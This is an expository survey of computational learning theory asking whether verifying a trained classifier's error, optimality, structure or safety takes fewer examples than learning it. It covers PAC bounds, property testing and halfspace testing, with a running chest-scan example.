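# Is verifying what a model learned provably harder than learning it?

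## What can be verified about a trained model, and at what cost

A machine learning algorithm takes in examples, such as a hundred thousand chest scans that radiologists have marked normal or abnormal, and outputs a function that labels any new scan as one or the other. Computational learning theory studies this process mathematically and measures how many examples and how much computing time the algorithm needs. Checking the finished function is a separate problem. A hospital that buys it may want to know how often it errs, whether the same method could have produced a better one, whether it responds to lung tissue or to the mark that one make of scanner prints in the corner of the image, and whether any scan could make it fail disastrously. Depending on the question and the hospital's access to the function, checking can take far less data and computing time than training, about as much,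 or more.

### Finding a solution and checking one

A similar question in theoretical computer science is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, filling in a large Sudoku grid may take a long search, but checking a completed grid takes one pass over it. Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) similarly ask whether there are learning tasks in which finding a good function from data is harder than verifying one that somebody else proposes.

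Resolving P versus NP would not answer this question, because verifying a model is limited by data as well as computing time. Someone checking a Sudoku solution has the whole puzzle, whereas someone checking a scan classifier can only sample from the population of future patients. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) show that if every problem in NP had a fast randomized algorithm, then for almost all the classes of functions that theorists commonly study, a fast algorithm could learn from about as few examples as any algorithm could. They also prove that if some problem in NP has no such algorithm, there are classes that a slow algorithm can learn from a handful of examples but a fast one cannot. The hardness of NP therefore affects the running time of learning but not the minimum amount of data it requires.

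A completed Sudoku grid can be checked for correctness from the grid alone. A trained model doesn't provide similar evidence that it is the best possible model, just as a delivery route doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. The exact claim made about the model therefore matters a good deal.

### Learning from random examples

The standard mathematical account of learning is Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" model of 1984, or PAC learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out as follows. There is a set of possible inputs, an unknown probability distribution D over them, and an unknown *target function* f that gives each input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner receives independent random inputs from D, each with its label, and outputs a *hypothesis* h. A trained model is a hypothesis.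 Its *error*, or loss, is the probability that it gets a random input wrong:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D.

The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its hypothesis has error at most ε. The definition must allow some error ε because very rare inputs may never appear in the data, and some probability of failure δ because an unlucky sample may misrepresent the distribution. In the original version, the learner must succeed for every distribution D, which theorists call *distribution-free* learning.

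Nothing is learnable without some restriction on the target, so the learner works with a *class* of functions, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a given architecture. Servedio's first example is the class of conjunctions over n yes/no attributes, which are rules of the form "positive exactly when attribute 3 is present and attribute 17 is absent". The learner starts with all 2n possible conditions and, at each positive example, removes those that the example violates. The remaining conditions form the hypothesis. There are 3ⁿ conjunctions, and (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples suffice. For 1,000 attributes, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 110,000 examples. Any particular conjunction with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The bound also depends on the size of the class because the examples must rule out every such conjunction,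 and there may be nearly 3ⁿ of them.

For infinite classes, the *VC dimension*, d, replaces this count. It is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four points in every way, so linear classifiers in the plane have d = 3. Learning requires many examples when d is large because the labels of some points in such a set reveal nothing about the labels of the rest. If the distribution spreads a total probability of only a few ε over nearly all of these points, random examples rarely land on them, and the learner needs on the order of d/ε examples to see enough of them.

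That is the cost in the *realizable* case, where some function in the class labels the data perfectly. In the *agnostic* case nobody makes that assumption, and the learner has only to come within ε of the lowest error that any function in the class achieves. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, give a medical illustration: a detailed scan may fully determine whether an abnormality is present, by a rule too complex for the class of functions that the developers chose. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, states the best possible costs, up to constant factors:

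- realizable: (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples
- agnostic: (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples

The square comes from having to compare imperfect functions. Distinguishing a function that errs on 30% of cases from one that errs on 29% is like distinguishing two coins with slightly different biases, which takes about 1/ε² tosses when the biases differ by ε. Both formulas describe the worst distribution for the class. Real data are often easier to learn from, and a network may learn well from far fewer examples than its VC dimension suggests.

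All these counts refer to *samples*, which are labelled examples at random inputs. Some algorithms may also make *queries*, in which they choose an input and receive the function's value there.

### Four claims about a model

People who say that they have "verified" a model may mean any of four things.

- **The error claim:** the model's error is below ε.
- **The near-best claim:** no function in the class has an error lower than the model's by more than ε.
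- **The structure claim:** the function has a certain form, for example that it uses only certain inputs.
- **The never claim:** no input, however rare, makes the model do a given bad thing.

The error claim implies the near-best claim for the same ε, because no function can have an error below zero. None of the other implications among the four claims holds in general. A scan classifier with an error of 0.1% may rely entirely on the scanner's mark, if the hospital with that scanner also receives nearly all the sick patients. The mark is then a *shortcut feature*, which gives the same answers on most data as the *intended feature*, the state of the lung. The error claim is true of this classifier even though the structure claim that its makers care about is false. A classifier with an error of 15% may be the best one in its class. A model with any error rate above zero may or may not make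 the one mistake that its owners cannot tolerate.

### The model's own error

Checking the error claim takes few labelled examples, and the number does not depend on d. The checker runs the model on fresh examples and counts the mistakes. According to *Property Testing* (Ron, 2008), a checker can tell a model with error at most ε/2 from one with error above ε by taking 72/ε examples and accepting if the observed error is at most 3ε/4.

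With ε = 0.01, this means 7,200 examples. A model with error 0.005 makes 36 mistakes on average, a model with error 0.01 makes 72, and the checker accepts at 54 or fewer. Ron's bounds limit the chance of rejecting a model with error 0.005 to about 5%, and the chance of accepting one with error above 0.01 to about 11%. The number of examples grows only logarithmically as the permitted failure probability shrinks, so about 44,000 examples bring both chances below one in a million.

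If the class has VC dimension d = 1,000,000, learning to error 0.01 in the realizable case takes on the order of d/ε = 100 million examples. The formula omits a constant factor, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but even a tenth of it would be over a thousand times the 7,200 examples that the check requires. Doubling d doubles the number of examples needed for learning without changing the number needed for the check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe the gap in the realizable case as unbounded.

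This is because the model is one fixed function before the checker draws any examples, so the checker has only one average to estimate. The learner has to choose among all the functions in the class using the same data it judges them on, and some bad function may look good on that data by luck. The checker's examples must be fresh for the same reason. Practitioners usually keep some labelled examples out of training, called a *held-out set*, and the arithmetic above holds for such a set as long as nothing about it has influenced the model.

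This kind of check establishes an average over one distribution. It cannot rule out failures much rarer than one in a few thousand, and it applies to next year's patients only to the extent that they resemble those in the held-out set.

### The best error in the class

The near-best claim involves two quantities. Write L(h) for the model's own loss and L(C) for the lowest loss that any function in the class C achieves. The claim is that

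L(h) ≤ L(C) + ε.

The left-hand side, L(h), is easy to estimate. About 18,400 fresh examples give it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the class. L(C) is harder because it depends on every function in the class, including those nobody has written down. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis with a loss of 15%, which could be extremely good or very poor for its class, depending on L(C).

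Refuting the claim can be simple. If a rival vendor produces a function in the class with a loss of 10%, the buyer only has to measure that function's loss and the model's. Confirming the claim is harder if the model's own loss exceeds ε, because no single function's performance then shows that the class contains no better one. The obvious method is to draw a sample large enough to estimate the loss of every function in the class at once, which takes on the order of d/ε² examples, as many as agnostic learning does. With the same d and ε as before, this comes to 10 billion.

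A buyer who knows in advance that L(C) is zero, or at most ε/2, avoids this difficulty, because measuring the model's own loss is then enough. Knowing something about the distribution can also help. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, studied how much of the variation in a numerical label the best linear function of d variables can explain. If the variables are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if their correlations are known, on the order of √d examples are enough to estimate this quantity, although finding the function itself takes on the order of d. Their example is a research team that has genetic data on a few hundred patients, too few to build a predictor, and wants to know whether to collect more data of the same kind. They also prove that, with no restriction on the correlations or the size of the coefficients, some fixed fraction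 of d examples is too few even to distinguish labels that are a perfect linear function of the data from pure noise.

Cryptographic protocols for general computations can prove that the vendor carried out the training as promised, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would not show that the model is near-best. The vendor may have run the right program on skewed data, or the training may have settled on a poor solution although every step was correct. They propose that the vendor instead help to prove the near-best claim itself, in an exchange known as *PAC verification*. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a lower bound showing that, even with this help, the buyer needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples when the distribution is unknown, which is 10 million for the running figures.

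If an error below 1% is good enough for the buyer and the model achieves it, L(C) is of no practical interest. The near-best claim is worth verifying when the error is uncomfortably high and somebody must decide whether the training or the task is the cause.

### Unknown targets and models in hand

So far the checker has used the model only to count its mistakes. A claim about structure can concern either the target function or the trained model, and the checker has very different access to the two. The claim "Whether a patient is ill depends only on the lung region of the scan" is about the target function. Evidence for it comes from labelled cases, and a checker who invents a new scan cannot look up its true label. The claim "The model's output depends only on the lung region" is about a program, which the checker can run on any image, as often as computing resources allow, without new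 diagnoses. Unlimited queries to the model do not make its error easier to check, since each comparison also needs the true label, but they do change how hard it is to check a claim about the model's structure.

For example, the checker can erase the scanner's mark from an image and run the model again. If the output changes, the model uses the mark, but even a thousand unchanged outputs would not prove that it never does. Theorists therefore ask for something weaker. A function is *ε-far* from a property if it differs from every function with that property on more than a fraction ε of the distribution. Ron defines a *tester* as an algorithm that accepts functions with the property and rejects those that are ε-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. It may accept or reject any other function. Testing is essentially no harder than *proper* learning, in which the learner's hypothesis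 must itself have the property, and theorists hope that it is much easier.

The choice of distribution is critical because it determines how far a model is from ignoring the mark. Suppose that the mark and the state of the lung agree on 99.5% of scans. A model that uses only the mark then differs from a perfect lung-based function on just 0.5% of scans, so it is not 0.01-far from ignoring the mark, and a tester that measures distance on ordinary scans may accept it. The same model is far from ignoring the mark on images that combine marks and lungs at random, but collecting its answers on such images requires query access.

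A checker with the weights can also try to prove that a model never violates a property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test covers one input, whereas *formal verification* seeks a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region. In practice, the software searches for a counterexample, and the property holds if the software can show that none exists. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, consider networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive value and output zero otherwise. Suppose linear constraints describe the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs. Deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is then NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP, so P versus NP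 is directly relevant to verification. One bit per unit, recording whether the unit is active, is enough to certify a violation, because fixing those bits makes the network a linear function and standard methods can then quickly find a bad input. To certify that no violation exists, the verifier may have to rule out every pattern of bits, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of units.

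These methods work on networks of moderate size, but networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The methods also need a formula for the forbidden behaviour. We can write one for a small change to an image changing its label, but not for the model missing a tumour, because nobody can define a tumour in terms of pixels.

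*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) relaxes the never claim so that a checker has to read only a few of the weights. Let output 1 stand for the forbidden act, so that the claim becomes "this network always outputs 0". Deciding this exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. The paper's tester accepts networks that always output 0 and rejects those that would still output 1 on more than a tiny fraction of inputs after any change to a fraction ε of the weights. The number of weights it reads does not depend on the size of the network, but it grows as 1/ε⁶, which is a million for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01, before a further logarithmic factor. The tester catches some networks for which a search with random inputs would need exponentially many tries, but it may accept a network that performs the forbidden act if changing a small share of the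 weights would be enough to stop it.

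## Turning a learning algorithm into a test

If an algorithm can learn functions with a given structure, a checker can test a claim that a function has that structure by running the algorithm and seeing whether it succeeds, instead of designing a new test. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron made this observation in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation* (1998). By then, computer scientists already had tests for particular algebraic properties, which they used to check whether programs computed the right function. According to Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, the 1998 paper began the systematic study of property testers and took PAC learning as its main point of reference.

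The tester receives a class C and random examples labelled by an unknown function f, which may be any function. In some versions of the problem, it may also query f. It must accept if f is in C and reject if f is ε-far from C. Kearns and Ron (1998), in *Testing Problems with Sub-Learning Sample Complexity*, describe one use for such a tester. A team has a fast algorithm that fits decision trees, which classify an input through a series of simple questions about it, and a slow one that trains neural networks and needs more data. Before training a network, the team could use a tester to check whether any small decision tree comes close to the target, without finding the tree.

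### Learn, then compare

Suppose that an algorithm L properly learns C, so that its hypothesis always belongs to C if f does. Ron gives the following tester:

1. Run L on examples labelled by f, asking for error at most ε/2 with failure probability at most 1/6.
2. Reject if L uses more examples or time than its guarantee allows, or if it fails to output a function in C.
3. Otherwise call the output h, draw 72/ε fresh examples, and count how often h and f disagree. Accept if they disagree on at most a fraction 3ε/4 of the examples.

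Step 2 is needed because L's guarantee applies only when f is in C. For any other f, L may output nonsense or never stop. Step 3 is the same calculation used to check a model's error, with h as the model.

If f is in C, L finds an h within ε/2 of f with probability at least 5/6. By that calculation, such an h fails the comparison with probability below 5%, so the tester wrongly rejects with probability at most about 22%, which is below the permitted 1/3. If f is ε-far from C, every function in C, including whatever h L outputs, disagrees with f on more than a fraction ε of the distribution, so the tester wrongly accepts with probability at most about 11%.

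For conjunctions over 1,000 attributes with ε = 0.01, the elimination algorithm needs about 220,000 examples to reach error 0.005 with the required confidence, and the comparison needs another 7,200. Learning a conjunction to error 0.01 took about 110,000, so the test needs about twice as many examples as learning. "No harder" allows for a constant factor of this kind.

A checker can also apply the procedure to a trained model by letting f be the model. The labels then come from running the model, so no doctors are needed to label the 227,000 examples. If a conjunction agrees with the model on nearly all fresh inputs, the model is close to a conjunction, however that conjunction was found. A rejection is weaker evidence in practice, because it depends on L's guarantee. The usual methods of training neural networks have no such guarantee, so if a network restricted to the lung region fails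 to imitate a scan classifier, the training may have gone badly. Even a successful imitation shows closeness only on the distribution the inputs came from, so success on ordinary scans doesn't rule out that the classifier reads only the scanner's mark.

The tester is also only required to accept functions that belong exactly to C. This is a problem with real labels, which contain mistakes. When somebody marks a negative case as positive, the elimination algorithm deletes every condition that the case violates, including correct ones. If 0.01% of labels are wrong, a sample of 220,000 contains about 22 mistakes, and the tester may reject a function that is almost exactly a conjunction. *Tolerant testing* requires the tester to accept functions that are close to the class as well. The same procedure can do this if L is a proper agnostic learner, which finds a function in C that is nearly as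 accurate as the best one there, even when none is perfect, but such learners are often much slower.

### The same access for both

The tester needs the same kind of access to the function as L. If L makes queries, the tester must make them too, and if L works only under the uniform distribution, the tester's verdict is reliable only under that distribution.

These conditions can greatly change the number of examples needed. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) lists the known bounds for testing conjunctions over n attributes. With random examples from the uniform distribution, on the order of log n are enough for a fixed ε. A distribution-free tester needs on the order of n, up to logarithmic factors. This difference comes from the distribution, so comparing the uniform tester with a distribution-free learner would wrongly suggest that testing needs exponentially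 fewer examples than learning. On the order of log n examples are also enough to learn a conjunction under the uniform distribution. A conjunction of seven or more conditions on different attributes is true of less than 1% of inputs, so a learner can treat it as always false and only has to tell the shorter conjunctions apart.

The checker also cannot easily confirm that the distribution is a convenient one, such as the uniform distribution. Chen and colleagues point out that testing for uniformity over n binary attributes takes a number of samples exponential in n.

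### Learning through a larger class

The argument fails if L is improper, because L may then output a hypothesis h outside C. In that case, a close match between h and f shows only that f is close to the larger class that h came from.

The standard example is the class of three-term DNF formulas. Such a formula is positive when at least one of three conjunctions is true. It is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses, each an "or" of three conditions, one from each original conjunction. With 100 attributes, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses of up to three conditions. *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* explains how to learn formulas of this kind in polynomial time by keeping exactly the clauses that every positive example satisfies. The method learns every three-term formula, but its hypothesis comes from the larger class of all conjunctions of such clauses.

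Suppose the true rule for an illness is "(fever or cough) and (opacity or fluid)". The method learns this rule easily because it is a conjunction of two clauses. Written as an "or" of conjunctions, however, the rule needs four: fever with opacity, fever with fluid, cough with opacity, and cough with fluid. Consider the four possible patients with exactly one symptom and one finding. Any conjunction true of two of them is also true of someone who lacks both symptoms or both findings, so each patient needs a separate conjunction. If the four attributes are independent and each is present half the time, every three-term formula is therefore wrong about at least one patient in sixteen. The rule is 0.05-far from the class, but a tester that compared it with the learner's accurate hypothesis would accept it.

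Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in 1988 that the obvious remedy, looking for a three-term formula directly, is computationally hard. *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* notes that proper learning is infeasible even with two terms, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. For three terms, the usual proof starts from the NP-complete problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. The proof creates one attribute for each point. For each point, it adds a positive example that has every attribute except that point's own. For each link, it adds a negative example that lacks only the attributes of the two linked points.

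A valid colouring gives a three-term formula that matches the examples. The formula has one conjunction for each colour, which requires the attributes of all points of other colours. A red point's example lacks only that point's attribute, which the red conjunction does not require, so the example satisfies it. A link's example lacks the attributes of two points with different colours, so it fails all three conjunctions. Conversely, any three-term formula that matches the examples gives a valid colouring, in which each point takes the colour of a conjunction that its example satisfies. An algorithm that quickly finds matching three-term formulas could therefore quickly solve the colouring problem.

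The same construction shows that *testing* for a three-term formula can be hard. If the distribution gives each of the N examples equal probability and ε is slightly below 1/N, then either some three-term formula matches every label, or every such formula errs with probability at least 1/N and the labels are ε-far from the class. A distribution-free tester that uses random examples must distinguish these cases. If such a tester ran in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm. Assuming this is false, testing membership takes more computing time than improper learning.

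*Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova, 2025) attributes a similar argument to the 1998 paper: a tester for whether a network has a valid colouring with k colours solves the exact problem once ε is small enough. Some classes are hard to test even when ε is a constant. The 2025 paper also cites a proof that distribution-free testing for decision trees of a given size s is NP-hard, even though on the order of s log n examples contain enough information to decide.

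The obstacle in these cases is computing time rather than data. Goldreich shows that under the uniform distribution, even an improper learner can be turned into a tester that makes about the same number of queries. The tester learns a function h within 0.3ε of f, searches all of C for a function within 0.3ε of h, and then checks on fresh inputs that h and f are close. If f is ε-far from C, either the search or the check must fail, because otherwise f and some member of C would both be close to h, and therefore close to each other. The search requires no queries to f, but it may take an infeasibly long time. Goldreich notes, citing the 1998 paper, that the bound on running time fails when the learning is improper.

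There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to choose the three conjunctions in a three-term formula over 100 attributes. By a counting bound, a learner that could search them all would need only about 33,000 examples for ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence. The same bound gives about 91 million examples for the fast method, because its class is much larger.

So testing is no harder than learning, up to constant factors in both the number of examples and running time, when the learning is proper and the tester has the same access as the learner. Fitting a flexible surrogate to a model and finding that it matches does not test whether the model has a simpler structure. A better test for the surrogate's larger class would not help either because, as Ron observes, a tester for a class does not in general provide one for a smaller class inside it. For instance, the class of all functions has a tester that accepts every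 function without examining it.

### Tests that learn much less

The reduction gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed for testing, but the bound is often loose. *Efficiently Testing Sparse GF(2) Polynomials* (2008) points out that proper learning requires at least on the order of log n examples for nearly every interesting class of functions on n bits. A tester must therefore avoid learning the whole function if the number of examples it uses is not to grow with n.

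*VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) repeats an example from the 1998 paper in which the gap is about as large as possible. The class is all functions on n bits that equal 1 whenever the first bit is 1. The functions may take any values on the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, so a learner can't infer the label of one such input from the label of another. The VC dimension is therefore at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits, and distribution-free learning takes on the order of 2ⁿ examples for a fixed ε.

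The tester draws random examples and rejects if any of them has first bit 1 and label 0. It never rejects a function in the class. If f is ε-far, such examples make up more than a fraction ε of the distribution, because changing their labels to 1 would put f in the class. The probability that m examples include none of them is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε = 0.01, 300 examples are enough to reject an ε-far function with probability at least 95%, for any n.

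Many rules that a hospital might impose on a classifier have this form, such as "refer every scan of a child to a specialist". Checking such a rule requires no diagnoses, and the number of examples needed does not depend on how complicated the classifier is. The choice of distribution still matters, because if children account for fewer than 1% of scans, a model could break the rule for every child without being 0.01-far from obeying it. The hospital should therefore draw its 300 examples from children's scans alone.

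The first-bit class is artificial because the function's values on half of the inputs don't affect the property. Kearns and Ron found that testing takes far fewer examples than learning for a more natural class, the functions that divide the line from 0 to 1 into at most s intervals with alternating labels. Learning such a function takes on the order of s examples, even under the uniform distribution. Their tester divides the line into s/ε equal cells and compares the labels of pairs of examples that fall in the same cell. A function with at most s intervals changes its label in only a small fraction of the cells, so nearly all pairs agree. If the function is ε-far from every function with at most s/ε intervals, more of the pairs disagree.

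The tester needs about √s random examples to get such pairs when ε is fixed, for the same reason that two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday. If it can make queries, it chooses the pairs itself and needs about 1/ε² of them, however large s is. Fitting a function to √s examples would give the tester no information, because every labeling of so few points, even a random one, matches some function with s intervals.

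This tester may give either verdict on a function with more than s intervals but no more than s/ε. Blais and colleagues cite a later method that removes this gap and still uses about √s examples, under any distribution the tester knows in advance. They also prove that when the distribution is unknown, a tester that relies on random examples needs at least on the order of s/log s of them, nearly as many as learning requires. They find similar limits for several other natural classes.

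## Testing whether data fit a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each of n measurements by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Its flat boundary cuts the n-dimensional space of inputs in two, so theorists call it a *halfspace*. Researchers with 10,000 gene measurements per patient might want to know whether any halfspace separates the sick from the healthy before they pay for enough data to find it. An auditor might ask whether a trained model behaves like a halfspace, because a halfspace has one weight per measurement, which people can inspect. But the test doesn't reveal the weights. A model that outputs 1 whenever the scanner's mark is present would pass, because it is also a halfspace.

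The VC dimension of halfspaces is n + 1, so learning one takes on the order of n examples for a fixed ε. Knowing the distribution doesn't necessarily reduce this number. According to *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018), the lower bound holds even when the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The number of examples needed for testing varies much more. The table gives the main bounds, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε.

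| What the checker has | Cost | For n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, with a known Gaussian or uniform distribution | independent of n | same as for n = 10 |
| Random examples from a known Gaussian | √n | 100 |
| Random examples from an unknown distribution | n | 10,000 |
| For comparison: learning the halfspace | n | 10,000 |

### Testing under a known distribution

Under the standard Gaussian distribution, each measurement independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let f(x) be the label of input x, either +1 or −1. The testers use the function's *centre*, which is the average of f(x)x, or the average input after reversing the sign of every input labelled −1. If f is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, the centre lies on the positive side and its squared distance from the origin is 2/π, or about 0.64. No other kind of function that labels half the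 inputs positive has a centre this far from the origin. For example, a function that is positive when the first two measurements have the same sign gives x and −x the same label, so their contributions cancel and the centre is at the origin. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues note in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) that functions ε-far from every halfspace fall short of the maximum by at least the order of ε². If the boundary misses the origin, the maximum depends on the share of positive labels, which the tester also estimates.

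Finding the centre would take on the order of n examples, because the centre determines the halfspace. Its squared length is easier to estimate. It equals the average of f(x)f(y)(x·y) over independent pairs of inputs, where x·y is the sum of the products of their corresponding measurements. With 10,000 measurements, x·y is typically about 100 in size and may have either sign, so a single pair gives almost no information about an average of at most 0.64. Even if the tester divides 1,000 examples into 500 separate pairs and averages over them, the typical error is about 4.5.

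In *Active Property Testing* (2011), Balcan, Blais and colleagues reduced the error by using every pair of examples. The same 1,000 examples form 499,500 pairs, which lowers the typical error to about 0.14. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, about √n examples are enough. Balcan and colleagues prove that a few unusual inputs rarely distort many of the pairs, even though the pairs overlap. They also prove that no method can use fewer than about √n examples, up to logarithmic factors.

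The √s in Kearns and Ron's interval tester comes from the same count of pairs, although the tester uses only pairs that fall in the same cell. This method is hard to extend to decision trees with s leaves over several measurements, because a fine grid then has so many cells that finding two examples in the same one takes more examples than learning does. Kearns and Ron use several coarser grids instead, which makes the test much weaker. With two measurements, a version that uses about s^(3/4) examples only has to reject functions that are almost indistinguishable from coin tosses, in that they differ from every tree of a certain larger size on more than 49.95% of inputs.

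Queries remove the dependence on n. Matulef, O'Donnell, Rubinfeld and Servedio gave the first halfspace tester of this kind, for both the Gaussian distribution and the uniform distribution over n binary attributes. A later method for the Gaussian, by Mossel and Neeman, draws two correlated random inputs and checks whether their labels match. With a correlation of 0.1, the labels match 53.2% of the time for a halfspace through the origin and 50.2% of the time for the function that compares the signs of two measurements. A few thousand pairs are enough to distinguish these two functions for any n, because each comparison has only two possible results.

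Since researchers studying a disease can't make such queries, Balcan and colleagues consider *active testing*, in which the tester sees many unlabelled inputs from the distribution and chooses which ones to have labelled. Testing for unions of intervals then takes a constant number of labels, but testing for halfspaces under the Gaussian still takes at least about n^(1/3), or about 22 when n = 10,000. An auditor of a trained model can use the query testers, which need fewer labels, but their results apply to Gaussian or uniform inputs, which may be very unlike real scans.

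### Random labels and the size of the support

A tester that works for every distribution loses most of this advantage. Blais and colleagues proved that it needs at least on the order of n/log n random examples, or about 1,100 for n = 10,000. They did so by reducing the problem of estimating a distribution's *support size* to halfspace testing. The support size is the number of distinct inputs the distribution can produce.

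The proof uses the *lower VC dimension* of a class, which is the largest k for which its functions can label every set of k points in all possible ways. The ordinary VC dimension requires this of only one set of k points. Over the whole space, the lower VC dimension of halfspaces is only 2, because no halfspace can label the middle of three points on a line positive and the outer two negative. But Blais and colleagues can choose the set of points from which the distribution draws. If no n + 1 of these points lie on a common hyperplane, halfspaces in n dimensions can label every n + 1 of them in all possible ways, so the lower VC dimension equals the VC dimension.

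Suppose that n = 10,000 and a coin toss has fixed the label of each of 50,005 such points. Consider two possible distributions:

- If the distribution's support contains only 10,001 of the points, some halfspace matches all of their labels. The examples look exactly as if that halfspace had produced them, so the tester must accept.
- If the support contains all 50,005 points, there are 2^50,005 possible labellings. Halfspaces can produce fewer than one in 10^3,700 of them. Even allowing for a small fraction of errors, random labels are almost certainly far from every halfspace, so the tester must reject.

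The labels are random in both cases, so they don't help distinguish the two. The only useful information is how often inputs repeat, so any correct tester must also distinguish a small support from a large one.

Telling a small support from a large one would be easy if all points in the support were equally likely. A sample of 500 would contain about twelve matching pairs if the support were the small one and two or three if it were the large one. But an unknown distribution may make some points much more likely than others. Gregory and Paul Valiant, and later Wu and Yang, showed that unequal probabilities can make the pattern of repeats nearly the same for both supports. Distinguishing them then takes on the order of n/log n samples.

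The argument applies to any class for which a suitable set of points exists. Blais and colleagues prove a lower bound of nk/log(nk) for intersections of k halfspaces, and nearly k/log k for decision trees of size k. For classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial in 10,000 measurements with a threshold, the VC dimension is about 50 million and the lower bound is about 2.8 million examples. These bounds are all close to the number of examples needed for learning, so for many of the classes that people would most like to test, no test of whether the class fits the data can use far fewer examples than learning does.

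*Monotone* functions are an exception. A function is monotone if increasing an input never changes the output from 1 to 0. For example, a monotone diagnostic rule never withdraws a diagnosis because the patient has an additional symptom. Two examples can prove that a rule is not monotone, if one patient has all of the other's symptoms and more but gets the lower output. Monotone functions can produce every labelling of a set of points exactly when no two of the points are comparable in this way. So if they can produce every labelling of each small subset, they can also produce every labelling of the whole set, and none of those labellings is far from monotone. Blais and colleagues give a tester for monotone functions that needs substantially fewer examples than learning, even when the distribution is unknown.

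### Removing the logarithm

The n/log n bound still allowed testing to need about nine times fewer examples than learning at n = 10,000. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, ruled this out by proving that testing takes on the order of n/ε examples, the same as learning. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, n/ε is a million.

A logarithmic saving seemed plausible for halfspaces because some other classes have one. Functions that are positive on at most k inputs take on the order of k examples to learn but only k/log k to test, because a tester can estimate the number of positive inputs before seeing most of them. Such a tester must sometimes reject a function that belongs to the class. The simplest halfspace tester accepts exactly when some halfspace matches all the examples, so it never rejects a halfspace. Under a Gaussian distribution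 in n dimensions, it cannot reject anything until it has at least n + 2 examples, because some halfspace matches any labelling of the first n + 1. The 2026 result shows that, across all distributions, no tester using random examples improves on this simple one by more than a constant factor.

The proof hides the label inside the input. Each input is a list x of n random signs, followed by the digits of a whole number. That number is the sum of the signs in x, weighted by a secret list of weights called the *key* and rounded down, plus the label, which is +1 or −1. Anyone with the key can subtract the unrounded sum from the number, and the result has the same sign as the label because rounding changes the sum by less than 1. This calculation is a weighted sum of the signs and digits in the input, so a halfspace produces the labels. In a second version, the number hides an unrelated random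 sign instead of the label, and the labels are far from every halfspace.

A tester must distinguish the two versions without the key. Each example gives one equation about the n unknown weights, so with far fewer than n examples many keys remain possible. For almost any data from the first version, a slightly different and equally likely key would produce the same data in the second. The team found this construction by asking ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for ideas and then correcting its drafts. They make the number of examples needed grow with 1/ε by adding one uninformative input that appears with probability 1 − ε, so only a fraction ε of the examples give information about the key.

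Queries do not help much here either. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* cites a proof by Chen and Patel that a distribution-free tester needs nearly n queries. So an auditor who can run a model on any input but knows nothing about the distribution of real cases needs almost as much data to test for a halfspace as to learn one.

### Testers that may abstain

The auditor could assume that the distribution is Gaussian and use a fast tester, but its verdict could not be trusted if the assumption were false. The auditor can't check the assumption first, because no finite number of samples can establish that an unknown distribution is exactly, or even nearly, Gaussian. *Distribution-robust testing*, which Chen, Ferreira Pinto, Harms and Servedio introduced in November 2026, allows a tester to abstain. If it accepts or rejects, its verdict must meet the usual standard for every distribution,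 except with small probability. It may abstain only if the distribution differs from the one it was designed for. The idea comes from testable learning, which places a similar requirement on learners.

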